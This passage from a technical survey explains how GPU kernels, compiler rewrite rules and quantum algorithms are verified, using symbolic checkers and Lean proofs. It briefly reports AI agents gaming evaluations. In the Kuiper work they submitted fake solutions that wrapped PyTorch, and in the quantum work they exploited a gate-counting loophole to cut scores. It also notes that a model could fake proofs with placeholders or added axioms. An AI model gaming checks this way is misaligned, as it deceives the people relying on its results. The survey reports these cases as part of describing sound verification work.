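and then replaces m with m′. It starts with m = −∞ and d = 0. After it reads a, m is a and d is 1. After it reads b, m is the larger of the two numbers, which we can call M, and d is e^(a−M) + e^(b−M). The first output is

e^(a−M) / (e^(a−M) + e^(b−M)).

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^M turns this into the ordinary formula. The second output works the same way, so the two kernels are equivalent for all values of a and b.

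### Why Volta needs only one schedule

A GPU can interleave the steps of its threads in many ways. Two threads with ten steps each have 184,756 possible orders if there is no barrier. Volta tries only one order. It runs thread 0 until it finishes or reaches a barrier, then does the same with thread 1, and so on. Once all the threads required at a barrier have reached it, they continue. If every unfinished thread is waiting at a barrier and none can continue, Volta reports a deadlock.

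Volta also records which threads have read or written each memory cell since they last synchronized. If the programmer forgot the barrier in the ordinary softmax kernel, thread 0 would run to the end and read the cell meant for e^b before thread 1 had written to it. When thread 1 then wrote to that cell, Volta would report a data race.

One schedule is enough because of a property called *confluence*. Two steps by different threads can run in either order without changing the result if they use different memory cells or if both only read. Volta reports the remaining cases as races, unless a barrier fixes their order. So if one schedule finishes without a race or deadlock, every other schedule ends with the same formulas. Driscoll and colleagues proved confluence for a small model of PTX in the proof assistant Agda. They also proved that every race Volta reports can happen under some schedule.

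The argument works only if the data can't change which steps a thread takes. For Volta to check a kernel, the number of threads, the array sizes, the memory addresses and the outcome of every branch must therefore be known in advance. A branch may depend on a thread's number or a loop counter, but not on the input values. Matrix multiplication, convolution and attention usually meet this condition. Kernels that sort numbers or pick the largest few don't, so Volta rejects them.

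### Deciding whether two formulas are equal

A checker can compare two polynomials by their coefficients. Driscoll and colleagues proved that a similar method works for sums of the form

p_1 e^(h_1) + … + p_m e^(h_m),

where each p and h is a polynomial in the inputs and the exponents all differ by more than a constant. Such a sum is zero everywhere only if every p is zero. With one variable, this is because one of the exponentials eventually dwarfs all the others. Nothing can cancel it, so its coefficient must be zero, and the same argument then applies to the terms that remain.

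To compare the two softmax formulas, we can cross-multiply and subtract:

e^a (e^(a−M) + e^(b−M)) − e^(a−M) (e^a + e^b)
= e^(2a−M) + e^(a+b−M) − e^(2a−M) − e^(a+b−M).

Each exponential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the difference is zero whatever the value of M. The theorem doesn't cover maximums or exponentials inside other exponentials. Volta has extra rules that handle the forms common in machine learning, but it may still fail to recognize that some formulas of these kinds are equal.

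The SMT solver Z3 could not check equivalence for larger kernels. Driscoll and colleagues used Z3 to compare a single output cell of FlashAttention with ordinary attention, where each softmax covers 512 numbers. It stopped without an answer after three seconds, or after more than five minutes when they added the rule e^x e^y = e^(x+y). Volta took about 6.4 seconds for the first cell, and typically 0.09 seconds for each later one because neighbouring cells share much of their formulas.

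### What Volta has checked

Volta took less than three minutes on every benchmark:

| Kernels | Result | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Seven ways to add up numbers, from an Nvidia tutorial | 4 passed, 3 had races | under 0.01 seconds |
| Seven matrix multiplications from another tutorial | all passed | 121–135 seconds |
| Three FlashAttention kernels | all passed | 158–163 seconds |
| One AI-written convolution | passed | 46 seconds |
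| Three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code | all passed | 42–53 seconds |
| Three matrix multiplications from a compiler | all passed | 4–79 seconds |

The three kernels with data races assume that groups of 32 threads run in lockstep without a barrier, which Nvidia no longer guarantees. Language models optimized the convolution over 13 rounds, and the resulting kernel ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's version.

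In each case, however, Volta compared only block 0 of the two kernels. The tutorial's kernels multiply 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, and each block computes a 64-by-64 tile of the output, so Volta checked one tile of 4,096. Extending the result to the whole output requires assuming that the other tiles behave the same way. An error in handling leftover tiles at the edge of a matrix, for example, wouldn't show up in block 0. Checking every tile in sequence would take about six days, although separate machines could share the work.

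Volta also has to execute every step of the reference, and symbolic execution is much slower than an ordinary run. Volta took 30 to 45 seconds to build the formulas for a single tile, which a GPU computes in a tiny fraction of a second. The extra time is worthwhile when one symbolic run replaces an unlimited number of test inputs. But if the reference takes exponential time, executing it symbolically will be impractical too.

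### Checking one output cell at a time

Dirigo, a tool by Biberstein and colleagues, saves work by checking individual output cells. It chooses an output cell, traces back to the inputs that affect it, and uses Z3 to check whether any input values could make the kernel and the reference differ there. Dirigo found 600 wrong kernels that had passed differential testing.

This finds bugs quickly because most faults affect many cells. Dirigo found 226 of the 600 by comparing formulas, and 218 of those showed up in the first cell it checked. It had already found the other 374 as races or invalid memory accesses while executing the kernels. Proving a kernel correct takes longer because Dirigo has to check every cell, which it did for 1,646 kernels. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that, among the kernels with no known bug, a full check would take under an hour for 58% and up to seven years for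 the slowest.

### RACER

Vu and Tan (2026), in *RACER*, describe a checker that they used to look for bugs in widely used GPU libraries. RACER executes all the blocks of both programs, so it can compare kernels that divide the work differently, which Volta can't do. A check has four main steps:

1. RACER compiles both programs to PTX and executes every thread on variables. Memory that the program never initialized also gets variables, since it could contain anything.
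2. For each output cell, it subtracts one formula from the other and simplifies the difference with a computer algebra system. For example, (x + y)² − (x² + 2xy + y²) simplifies to 0, which proves that the two formulas are equal.
3. If the difference doesn't simplify to zero, RACER replaces the variables with particular fractions and calculates the result exactly. Any nonzero result is a counterexample. For functions such as square roots, it calculates a range that must contain the result and checks that the range excludes zero.
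4. If the cell is still undecided, Z3 looks for a proof or a counterexample. RACER confirms any counterexample by the method in step 3 before accepting it.

RACER returns "Equivalent" if it has proved every cell equal and "Inequivalent" if it has a counterexample. Otherwise it returns "Unknown", which may mean a bug or just a formula that was too hard.

One example is an old bug in a kernel from vLLM, a program for running language models. The kernel rotates pairs of numbers to encode the positions of words. For one family of models, it should have paired neighbours, but it paired the first number with the third. If the numbers are x0, x1, x2 and x3, and c and s are the cosine and sine of the angle, the first output should be c x0 − s x1, but the kernel computed c x0 − s x2. The difference is s(x1 − x2), which is 1 when s = 1, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, so the verdict is "Inequivalent".

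### Reusing a proof for other cells

A kernel usually applies the same formula to thousands of output cells, each with different inputs. RACER takes advantage of this with a technique called *shape reduction*. Suppose a candidate multiplies 2-by-2 matrices and adds the terms in reverse order. For the top left cell, the two formulas are

- reference: a11 b11 + a12 b21
- candidate: a12 b21 + a11 b11

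RACER proves that these two formulas are equal. For the cell to the right, it replaces b11 with b12 and b21 with b22 in both formulas. If the results match the formulas that the two programs produced for that cell, the same proof covers it. In a 64-by-64 product, one proof could cover all 4,096 cells. If the candidate has an error in the last column, its renamed formula won't match there, and RACER has to examine those cells separately.

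RACER executes both kernels in full at one chosen shape. Its shape reduction reuses proofs only among that shape's cells, so despite the name, it doesn't extend a proof from small arrays to large ones.

In one attention kernel, 16 proofs covered 2,048 cells and cut the checking time from 205 seconds to 17. Vu and Tan compared the two approaches on 38 kernels at four times their original shape and found a smaller average gain. Shape reduction cut the time spent on proofs from 18.7 seconds to 2.1, but symbolic execution, which runs the two programs on variables, still took about 28 seconds and takes most of the time at larger shapes.

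### The bugs that RACER found

Vu and Tan collected 2,408 kernels from 41 projects. For 1,698 of them, RACER proved equivalence for at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in any other. It flagged 197 as possibly faulty, timed out on 14, and rejected 499 because they used features it doesn't support.

Some of the references were independent implementations, and others were simple programs that AI agents drafted for the study. In other cases, RACER compared a kernel with itself under different settings that should not affect the result. That comparison can't detect a mistake that is the same under both settings.

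The study identified 82 bugs in 23 libraries, 76 of them previously unknown. So far 41 of the new ones have been confirmed: the libraries' developers fixed 29 and acknowledged 4, and independent contributors validated 8. Vu and Tan give four reasons why tests miss such bugs:

| Why tests miss the bug | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It needs a rare input value | 7 | A function should return 0 when its input exactly equals a threshold, but it returns the input |
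| It depends on something the test doesn't vary | 11 | A sum starts from whatever its memory cell already contained |
| It affects memory the test doesn't inspect | 6 | A kernel writes 4,096 values to an output with room for 64 |
| Its effect is smaller than the tolerance | 6 | A formula adds a small constant that it should subtract |
| Other | 52 | The wrong pairs in vLLM |

The tolerance example comes from a kernel that stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance of some data and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To recover v, the kernel calculates 1/r² + ε instead of the correct 1/r² − ε, which gives v + 2ε. If ε is 0.00001, the error is 0.00002, far below KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01. A symbolic comparison has no tolerance, so it detects the extra 2ε however small it is.

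Vu and Tan then considered an ideal differential tester that has an independent reference and tries every possible input at a configuration where the bug can occur. They assessed each bug without running an experiment and judged that this tester could catch 47 of the 82. Those 47 are the 7 that need rare values and 40 of the 52 in the last row. A tester could catch some of the remaining 35 in other ways, for instance by filling memory with random values before each run.

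Of the 82 bugs found with RACER, Nvidia's compute-sanitizer, which looks for memory and synchronization errors, detected 18. Volta detected 9, partly because instructions it doesn't support stopped it in 41 cases. The comparison includes no other bugs, so it can't show what RACER misses. RACER exposed 76 of the 82 automatically, and people found the other 6 by inspecting kernels that it had marked "Unknown".

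### TensorRight

None of these tools can leave the size open. Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, present a tool that can, but it checks rewrite rules instead of kernels. Compilers such as Google's XLA represent a machine-learning program as a graph of operations on whole arrays, also called tensors. A rewrite rule replaces part of that graph with something faster. The rule should work for arrays of any length and with any number of axes. (A list has one axis, a matrix has two, and a stack of matrices has three.)

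One such rule concerns padding. Adding p zeros to the front of a list Y and then q more should be the same as adding p + q zeros at once. Element i of the result is:

- two steps: 0 if i < q, otherwise 0 if i − q < p, otherwise Y[i − p − q]
- one step: 0 if i < p + q, otherwise Y[i − p − q]

TensorRight uses an SMT solver to check whether these can differ when p and q are not negative. The solver treats i, p, q and the length of Y as whole numbers with no upper limit, and Y as an unknown function that assigns a value to each position. It never writes out the list, so one proof covers every length.

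The number of axes can't be a variable in the same way, because each additional axis makes the formulas longer. Checking only one axis isn't enough, because a rule can hold for one axis and fail for two. Arora and colleagues describe such a rule, which equates two ways of shrinking an array. One keeps the first half along each axis, and the other keeps every second element. Both then set an element to zero if all its position numbers, counting from 0, are at least 1. The list 5, 6, 7, 8 shrinks to 5, 6 with the first method and 5, 7 with the second, and both then become 5, 0. In a matrix, the element at row 0, column 1 isn't set to zero, because its row number is 0. The first method takes this element from column 1 of the original matrix and the second takes it from column 2, so the results can differ.

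TensorRight therefore calculates how many axes it has to check. Suppose the padding rule failed for some array with five axes. Whether an element is padding depends on two conditions, "i is at least q on every axis" and "i is at least p + q on every axis". If a condition is true, it stays true when we remove axes, and if it is false, it stays false as long as we keep one axis on which it fails. We therefore need to keep at most two axes, one for each condition, for the rule to still fail. So if the rule holds for one axis and for two, it holds for any number.

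In general, the limit is the number of such conditions, plus one for each pair of different positions that the rule reads in the same array. The extra axes keep those positions distinct. If a rule treats several groups of axes differently, TensorRight calculates a limit for each group and checks every combination up to those limits.

Arora and colleagues applied the tool to all 175 rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier. It could express 121 of them and proved 115, 108 of them in less than a second each. It also proved a more general version of a rule that XLA's developers had restricted to simple cases, having chosen, according to a comment in their code, not to consider the general case.

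TensorRight can't handle operations that rearrange an array into a different shape. For rewrite rules that involve sums of unknown length, users have to suggest how the terms on the two sides correspond. Its proofs cover only the rule, so a kernel that carries out the new operation can still have bugs, such as missing the last tile.

### What the proofs cover

All four tools cover every input value, but they differ in how much of the output and which sizes they check:

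| Tool | What it compares | Output checked | Sizes covered by one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | two kernels | block 0 | one |
| Dirigo | a PyTorch program and an optimized version | some cells, or all if time allows | one |
| RACER | two kernels or sequences of kernels | every cell | one |
| TensorRight | the two sides of a rewrite rule | every cell | all, with any number of axes |

They also treat decimals as exact real numbers, so they don't detect excessive rounding error. For a kernel that runs at only one shape, a RACER proof establishes that it matches the reference, apart from rounding. For a library kernel that accepts any length, an engineer could run RACER at sizes around each block length, the same sizes used in differential testing. That would be a much stronger check than random testing at those sizes, but it wouldn't prove anything about other sizes. If the reference is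 too slow to run at full size, RACER can compare the programs only on smaller arrays, and someone still has to justify extending the result to larger ones.

Covering many array sizes is easier when the property is weaker than equivalence. Vu and Tan describe M2K, a tool that keeps array sizes as variables and checks only that a kernel stays within its memory. People can prove full correctness at every size in a proof assistant such as Lean. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) uses Lean to reason about AI-written kernels in 32-bit arithmetic instead of real numbers.

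## Machine-checked proofs of kernels and compiled code

Automatic checkers struggle with loops of unknown length, but a mathematician can prove in a few lines that a summation loop is correct for every length. A proof assistant lets a computer check such a proof. Until recently, people had to write machine-checked proofs by hand, often over months or years, but AI agents can now write many of them.

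### Why the author of a proof doesn't matter

The user of a proof assistant states a theorem in a formal language, for example that two functions return the same output on every input, and then writes a proof. A small checker at the assistant's core accepts the proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. Checking a SAT solver's proof log is similar, but steps in a proof assistant can use induction, so a finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

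If a language model cites a lemma that doesn't exist or skips a case, the checker rejects the proof, and the model can use the error message to try again. A proof accepted after a thousand failures is as valid as one accepted on the first attempt, whereas in a search that relies on tests, every extra candidate is another chance for a wrong program to pass.

A model could also use Lean's placeholder for unfinished proofs to fill a gap, or add an axiom that makes the theorem easier to prove. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, which exposes both. But it can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted, so someone has to set the statement in advance or read it afterwards.

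The checker can also have bugs. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in the checker, and links to two reports from August 2026 on bugs that affected its soundness. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and one command runs a proof through all of them.

### A loop invariant for a sum

Consider a program that adds up an array of n numbers:

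1. Set total to 0.
2. For each i from 0 to n − 1, add a[i] to total.
3. Return total.

The proof uses a loop invariant, like the one for division by repeated subtraction:

after i passes, total = a[0] + a[1] + … + a[i − 1].

- **Start:** After 0 passes, total is 0, which is the sum of no terms.
- **Step:** If the invariant holds after i passes, the next pass adds a[i], so it also holds after i + 1.
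- **End:** The loop stops after n passes, so total is the sum of all n terms.

The same step covers every pass. The sum on the right is the specification. The proof doesn't require computing it, so it wouldn't matter if that were slow.

If the loop stops one pass early, the start and the step still hold, but at the end the invariant covers only the first n − 1 terms, so the proof fails. Tests on random inputs missed a mistake of this kind in the kernel that added 32 numbers instead of 64.

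Online softmax has an invariant too. The symbolic comparison by Driscoll and colleagues needed a fixed length, but this argument doesn't. After the program reads v_1 to v_i, m is the largest of them and

d = e^(v_1 − m) + … + e^(v_i − m).

After the program has read i numbers, m is their maximum and d is the sum of e^(v_j − m) over them. When the next number v arrives, the program multiplies d by e^(m − m′), where m′ is the new maximum. This turns each e^(v_j − m) into e^(v_j − m′). Adding e^(v − m′) then completes the sum for i + 1 numbers. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) uses this invariant to prove a simple version of FlashAttention correct.

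### Safety and functional correctness

Some proofs about kernels establish only memory safety or race freedom, which do not guarantee a correct output. *Memory safety* means that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it may use, and *race freedom* means that it has no data races. *Functional correctness* means that its output meets the specification. *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust* (Pasham, 2026) gives the example of a program that computes a[i] − b[i] instead of a[i] + b[i], which is safe but produces the wrong result unless b[i] is 0.

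Safety is usually easier to prove than functional correctness because it needs no reference and depends mostly on which addresses each thread uses and where the barriers are. But only a proof of functional correctness rules out a kernel that returns zeros, or the kind Martínez and Sorensen worry about, which behaves normally until it finds a secret value in its input.

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses agents to try to prove that AI-written CUDA kernels are safe and functionally correct. To prove safety, one agent adds annotations that state which threads may use which memory cells, and the VerCors verifier checks the annotations. Each cell has a total permission of 1. A thread needs all of it to write to the cell and any fraction of it to read, so no thread can write to a cell while another is using it. To prove functional correctness, a second agent writes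 proofs in Rocq.

On KernelBench's 100 simplest tasks (Level 1), ProofWright proved memory safety and race freedom for 74% of the kernels but equivalence to the reference for only 14%. The equivalence proofs cover kernels that apply a formula to each element separately. Verification took about three minutes per kernel on average.

One faulty kernel computes the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each thread handles four numbers, and the first thread of each block handles leftovers. Threads from different blocks can write to the same leftover cell if the input length isn't a multiple of 4 and, in the code as printed, blocks have only one or two threads, far fewer than usual. Unit tests and Nvidia's race detector both missed the fault. It might not matter to a team that always uses large blocks, but a proof for every block size has to cover it.

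### Kuiper

Martínez and Sorensen had agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language designed for proof. A programmer writes the kernel, its specification and its invariants together, and Kuiper produces CUDA code from the result. Kuiper is built on F\*, a programming language whose verifier uses an SMT solver.

In Kuiper's textbook matrix multiplication, each thread may read A and B and owns one cell of the output. The loop invariant is that after l passes, the thread's running total equals the sum of the first l products for that cell's row and column. Another proof combines the threads to show that the whole output is correct. That proof would fail for the faulty launch that leaves out the last cell at side 4,097, because no thread owns that cell.

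The team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to produce verified versions of all 100 Level 1 tasks. Much of the work went into general components, such as a routine for summing an array of any length. Once these existed, a new kernel typically took 60 to 150 lines. After the agent had verified one of the four loss functions (which measure a model's error), the other three were variants of about 60 lines each.

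Some specifications, such as the one for ReLU, require exactly the right floating-point result. The paper reports 14 of these in its text but marks 22 in its appendix. The rest require only that the result would be correct in exact arithmetic, with no limit on rounding error. A few technical proofs about which parts of the GPU can use which resources are still missing.

People planned the larger components, helped when agents got stuck and reviewed every solution, partly to catch specifications that were too weak. Early on, the agents repeatedly submitted fake solutions, including wrappers that just called PyTorch. The team banned these in writing and sometimes ran a "skeptic" agent to look for more.

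### LARK

LARK starts from an existing kernel instead of asking the model to write in a special language. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, describe a system that proves a kernel equivalent to a PyTorch reference in five steps:

1. **Model the GPU in advance.** Experts check a Lean model of the GPU's memory, registers and barriers, along with a definition of every supported instruction. The team measures each definition against a real GPU. This happens once per programming language, before anyone submits a kernel.
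2. **Translate the kernel.** A fixed program reads the kernel into Lean and writes it back out, and the two texts must match byte for byte. It refuses any kernel with instructions that the model doesn't cover.
3. **Prove race freedom.** Between two barriers, no thread may write to a cell that another thread reads or writes. If this holds, LARK can run the threads one after another in its model, as Volta does.
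4. **Split the kernel into segments.** An agent groups the instructions into larger units, such as loops with a counter. Lean checks that the new version does exactly what the original instructions do.
5. **Prove each segment against PyTorch's meaning.** Agents prove what each segment computes and use induction for the loops. Together, these proofs show that the output equals the reference's.

Their main example is an AI-written matrix multiplication of about 300 lines in PTX. In each of 16 passes, a group of 32 threads copies a slab of A and a slab of B into shared memory, waits at a barrier, and multiplies them. The threads must wait at another barrier before the next pass, because otherwise a fast thread can overwrite a slab that a slow thread is still reading.

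A test can miss this because, on a particular GPU, all 32 threads may finish reading in time. LARK's race-freedom proof fails and identifies two threads that use the same cell. With the barrier restored, the proof succeeds. The 16 passes then become one loop whose invariant is again a partial sum. After j passes, each running total is the sum of the first 16j products for its output cell.

Splitting the kernel lets the agent prove a loop's body once and reuse the result. When the team skipped this step for a FlashAttention kernel, the agent used 29% more input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) on the proof.

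The team tested LARK on KernelCraft, a set of GPU programming tasks, using one fixed kernel for each task and language. Level 1 has 12 single operations, and Level 2 has five combinations, including FlashAttention. GLM 5.3 verified 10 of the 12 Level 1 kernels in PTX, 10 in HIP (AMD's counterpart to CUDA) and 9 in CUDA. Opus 5.5 verified all five Level 2 kernels in PTX, while GLM 5.3 verified one. Two smaller models verified a quarter of Level 1. The failures were proofs that ran out of attempts or money, so they aren't evidence that the kernels were wrong.

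These proofs took a lot of computation. GLM 5.3 read an average of 315 million tokens and wrote 8 million for each PTX kernel it verified at Level 1. At Level 2, Opus 5.5 read an average of 107 million tokens and wrote 1.7 million per kernel.

To test whether LARK would accept faulty kernels, the team made 42 kernels with one mistake each. LARK rejected all of them, but it also rejects correct kernels that it can't prove correct, so a rejection alone is weak evidence that it found the mistake. In 28 of the 42 cases, it either found a race or showed that the kernel computed the wrong function.

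Zhang and colleagues also tried to verify ten kernels from popular open-source libraries and succeeded with nine. In the tenth, a softmax kernel from the llm.c project, one thread reads an output cell while another may be writing to it. The race is harmless because the kernel discards the value, but LARK rejects every race it finds. The team had to adapt the kernels before verifying them. In nine of the ten, the changes affected the code's meaning, for example by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one, so the theorems apply to the adapted versions.

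### TensorLean

TensorLean, from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, works on unmodified production kernels. Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, describes how it works. A developer writes a specification in Lean using operations named after PyTorch's. TensorLean compiles the kernel to PTX and works out which memory accesses must happen before which others. It then uses Lean and two SMT solvers to prove four properties:

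- The kernel has no data races.
- It always finishes.
- Its output is within a stated tolerance of the correct one.
- It leaves all other memory unchanged.

If TensorLean can't handle a loop unaided, a developer can add an assertion to the code. TensorLean must prove the assertion before using it.

The team checked 149 kernel instances, including every kernel in FlashAttention-2, -3 and -4, on a 16-core workstation. TensorLean proved 83 of them correct. The other 66 led the team to 38 bugs in six projects, including 23 in FlashAttention, and the team reported all 38 to the developers. Nineteen of the bugs involved wrong memory accesses, and seven were data races.

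One of the races, in FlashAttention-4, never appeared in 17,760 test runs. Even if those runs were independent, the 3/N bound would show only that the race occurs in fewer than about one run in 5,900. A kernel just within that limit could still fail well over a hundred times in a million runs.

The specifications total 10,278 lines, compared with 151,285 lines of kernel source, so there is much less to review.

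### One shape or every shape

Like the automatic checks by Vu and Tan, a LARK theorem covers every input value, but only at the shape the task declares. A library kernel that accepts many shapes would need a separate proof for each, and each proof would take perhaps a hundred million tokens or more.

Koska and colleagues wrote a Lean model of PTX and, with several AI models, proved a range of kernels correct for every size each kernel accepts. Their simplest matrix multiplication kernel works for any three dimensions. Another, which uses the GPU's special matrix hardware, requires two dimensions to be multiples of 16 and the third to be a multiple of 8, and the theorem states these conditions. They also proved correct a kernel in which threads take jobs from a shared counter, so what each thread does depends on the data. Driscoll and colleagues' checker would reject such a kernel.

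The proofs for the kernels' 454 instructions take 34,034 lines, or about 75 per instruction. One matrix multiplication of 98 instructions accounts for half of those lines. The team wrote the kernels by hand to keep them simple, and real compiler output would probably be harder to verify.

The theorems also leave out some things that the other systems prove. They show that any run that finishes gives the right answer, but not that every run finishes. They also assume that the kernel never does anything PTX leaves undefined.

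| System | Safety properties proved | What it proves about the output | Sizes covered by one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWright | memory safety and race freedom | matches the reference, for a few simple kernels | those that the annotations allow |
| Kuiper | memory safety and race freedom | matches the specification, usually ignoring rounding | all that meet the stated conditions |
| LARK | race freedom, but not staying within allocated memory | equals the reference in exact arithmetic | one |
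| TensorLean | race freedom and no changes to other memory | within a stated tolerance | those that the specification allows |
| Koska and colleagues' PTX model | none separately | equals the specification in exact arithmetic, if the run finishes | all that meet the stated conditions |

All of these results depend on an accurate model of how the GPU behaves. With that caveat, a proof for every size completely solves the problem of the slow reference, because nobody has to run it.

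### Proofs about Signal's compiled code

Proofs of this kind now extend to much larger programs. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that write Lean proofs about software. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the system verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. A proof about source code may not apply to the compiled program if the compiler introduces a mistake, so verifying the machine instructions removes the need to trust the compiler.

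According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the Signal proofs cover a small test program built around one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library. They establish selected security guarantees rather than equivalence to a slower program, so their strength depends on how well people chose those guarantees.

Kohli and Chaudhuri report over three million lines of proofs, while EconoTimes reports about 6.5 million. Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, says that the work took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code. Human experts decided what to prove. As a test, the team put two old bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Both times, the system proved the copy insecure, which is more informative than failing to prove it secure.

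*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes similar work on cryptographic code written in Rust, with about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of AI-written proof. The estimated cost averaged a few dollars per line of Rust but varied widely between algorithms and models. At $3 a line, a 10,000-line library would cost $30,000 to verify.

### The speed of verified code

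LARK and TensorLean both check existing kernels, so a verified kernel runs as fast as it did before. If the proof shows that every memory access is valid, a compiler can also leave out the runtime checks on those accesses. Pasham describes a Rust kernel with Lean proofs of this kind that reached 2.118 quadrillion operations a second on an Nvidia B200 GPU without any runtime checks.

Verified code may be slower when people or agents write a new program to suit the proof. The AI-written Kuiper kernels are not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA, though Martínez and Sorensen put correctness first and expect to improve them. Kuiper itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because its developers had already written verified matrix multiplications that ran as fast as their unverified counterparts, and some were competitive with Nvidia's library.

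Outside GPU programming, a verified program can even execute fewer instructions than an unverified one that does the same job. One of Lean's new checkers, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision, executes 31% fewer instructions than the official checker on Lean's main mathematics library, according to de Moura. The two checkers are separate programs, so the proof didn't cause the saving.

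## Proving algorithms that cannot be run at the intended size

Sometimes neither the candidate algorithm nor the reference can be run at full size. Many quantum programs need computers that don't exist yet, and some algorithms for ordinary computers gain an advantage only on inputs too large to process. At those sizes, only a proof can show that the algorithm is correct and uses fewer resources.

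### Why quantum programs are hard to test

A quantum computer stores data in *qubits*. A group of n qubits can be in a *superposition*, a weighted combination of all 2^n strings of zeros and ones, so an ordinary computer may need 2^n numbers to describe it. That is about a quadrillion numbers for 50 qubits, and useful programs often need hundreds or thousands of qubits. Shirobokov and colleagues estimate that many promising applications need between 10^9 and 10^15 operations on error-corrected qubits. The first error-corrected processors will probably manage about a million operations.

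Debugging would be difficult even on a suitable machine. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *QEDIA* that measuring a quantum state generally changes it, and that physics doesn't allow anyone to copy an unknown state and inspect the copy.

### Preconditions and postconditions

A specification can describe a program by what is true before and after it runs. Suppose a program adds 1 to x. If the *precondition* x ≥ 0 holds, the *postcondition* x ≥ 1 will hold after the program runs. The proof usually works backwards from the postcondition. For x to be at least 1 at the end, it must have been at least 0 before the addition.

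In a quantum program, a condition may hold only with some probability. A proof of correctness therefore shows that the postcondition is at least as likely to hold at the end as the precondition was at the start.

Ren and colleagues verify a program that applies an operation that is expensive to build directly. A cheaper circuit succeeds with probability 3/4, and a helper qubit shows whether it worked. After a failure, the data qubit is back in its original state, so the program tries again, up to N times. The precondition is that N is at least 1 and the data qubit starts in some state. The postcondition is that the helper reports success and the data qubit is in the state that the expensive operation would have produced. Lean confirms that this happens with probability at least

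1 − 4^(−N).

With ten attempts, the chance of failure is below one in a million. The proof covers every N and every starting state.

### Cost as part of the specification

An evaluator normally times a candidate algorithm to see whether it is faster. When there is no machine to run the candidate on, its resource use has to be proved as well. Shirobokov and colleagues wrote each problem as a Lean file with one theorem about correctness and another about resource use. AI agents had to fill in the program, its resource use and both proofs.

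For most problems, the cost was

Q × T,

where Q is the number of qubits and T is the number of *T gates*, which are particularly expensive on error-corrected machines. The simplest other gates counted as free. If agents had to reduce only T, they could use ever more qubits to avoid T gates. If they had to reduce only Q, they could keep recomputing values instead of storing them.

When a program branches after a measurement, the total includes only the branch with the higher count. For a loop, the proof can multiply the count for one pass by the expected number of passes. If the program above had no limit on attempts, it would need 4/3 attempts on average, so its expected count would be 4/3 times the count for one attempt.

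A scoring rule can have loopholes too. Some agents exploited how a specification counted one type of gate to lower the score without improving the circuit, so the researchers revised it. A separate checker compared each submission with a frozen copy of the specification.

Each researcher ran a team of agents based on Gemini 4 Carbon and gave them general instructions to reduce the amount of computation, but no ideas specific to the problem. The teams shared verified programs through a wiki and discussed unproved ideas in online conferences every four hours. On average across the three scientific problems below, 61% of the reduction came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from the wiki. Because Lean had checked the shared programs, the teams could build on them without reviewing the code.

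### Arcsin, with and without a simulator

One problem, computing arcsin(y) for 25-bit numbers between −1 and 1 with an error of at most 0.000000125, allowed a direct comparison between testing and proof. Ordinary computers can simulate circuits for this task if the circuits use only a restricted set of gates. Such a circuit turns each combination of zeros and ones into a single other combination, possibly with a minus sign, so simulating it never requires tracking a large superposition.

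The agents first searched among these circuits and tested each one in seconds. They then switched to Lean proofs, at first with the same kinds of gates and later with a wider set:

| Circuit | Qubits | T gates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published baseline from 2018 | 245 | 440,576 | more than 108 million |
| Search with simulator tests | 102 | 4,884 | 498,168 |
| Lean proofs, gates still restricted | 100 | 4,152 | 415,200 |
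| Lean proofs, wider set of gates | 100 | 3,698 | 369,800 |

These figures follow the paper's appendix. In its main text, the restricted search accounts for the whole reduction to 415,200. In both versions, most of the improvement came from testing. The first search alone achieved a reduction by a factor of about 217, and the wider set of gates later brought a further 11% reduction.

That last saving came from changing how the circuit looks up coefficients in a table. The circuit divides the range from 0 to 1 into 440 intervals and approximates part of the function on each with a quadratic formula. To look up a coefficient, the restricted circuit computes many products of bits separately. The new circuit puts the coefficient's qubit in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, encodes the products in the relationship between the two states, and then combines the two states so that the correct bit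 remains. This takes about half as many T gates per product, but the fast simulator can't run it.

The final algorithm uses 290 times fewer resources than the baseline, though the baseline is old. Shirobokov and colleagues note that a recent circuit for one of the baseline's steps could reduce the baseline's resources by up to a factor of three. On the other hand, the baseline figure leaves out some parts of the circuit, and the baseline's error is about eight times the limit set for the agents.

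### Fusion, photochemistry and an enzyme

The three scientific problems were too large for any such simulator:

| Problem | Baseline qubits | New qubits | Baseline cost | Proved cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy loss of a particle in fusion fuel | 5,650 | 4,338 | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8 times |
| Motion in a light-driven molecule | 6,198 | 6,033 | 4.98 × 10^15 | 6.06 × 10^14 | 8.2 times |
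| Energies of a drug-metabolizing enzyme | 481 | 333 | 1.09 × 10^12 | 4.37 × 10^11 | 2.5 times |

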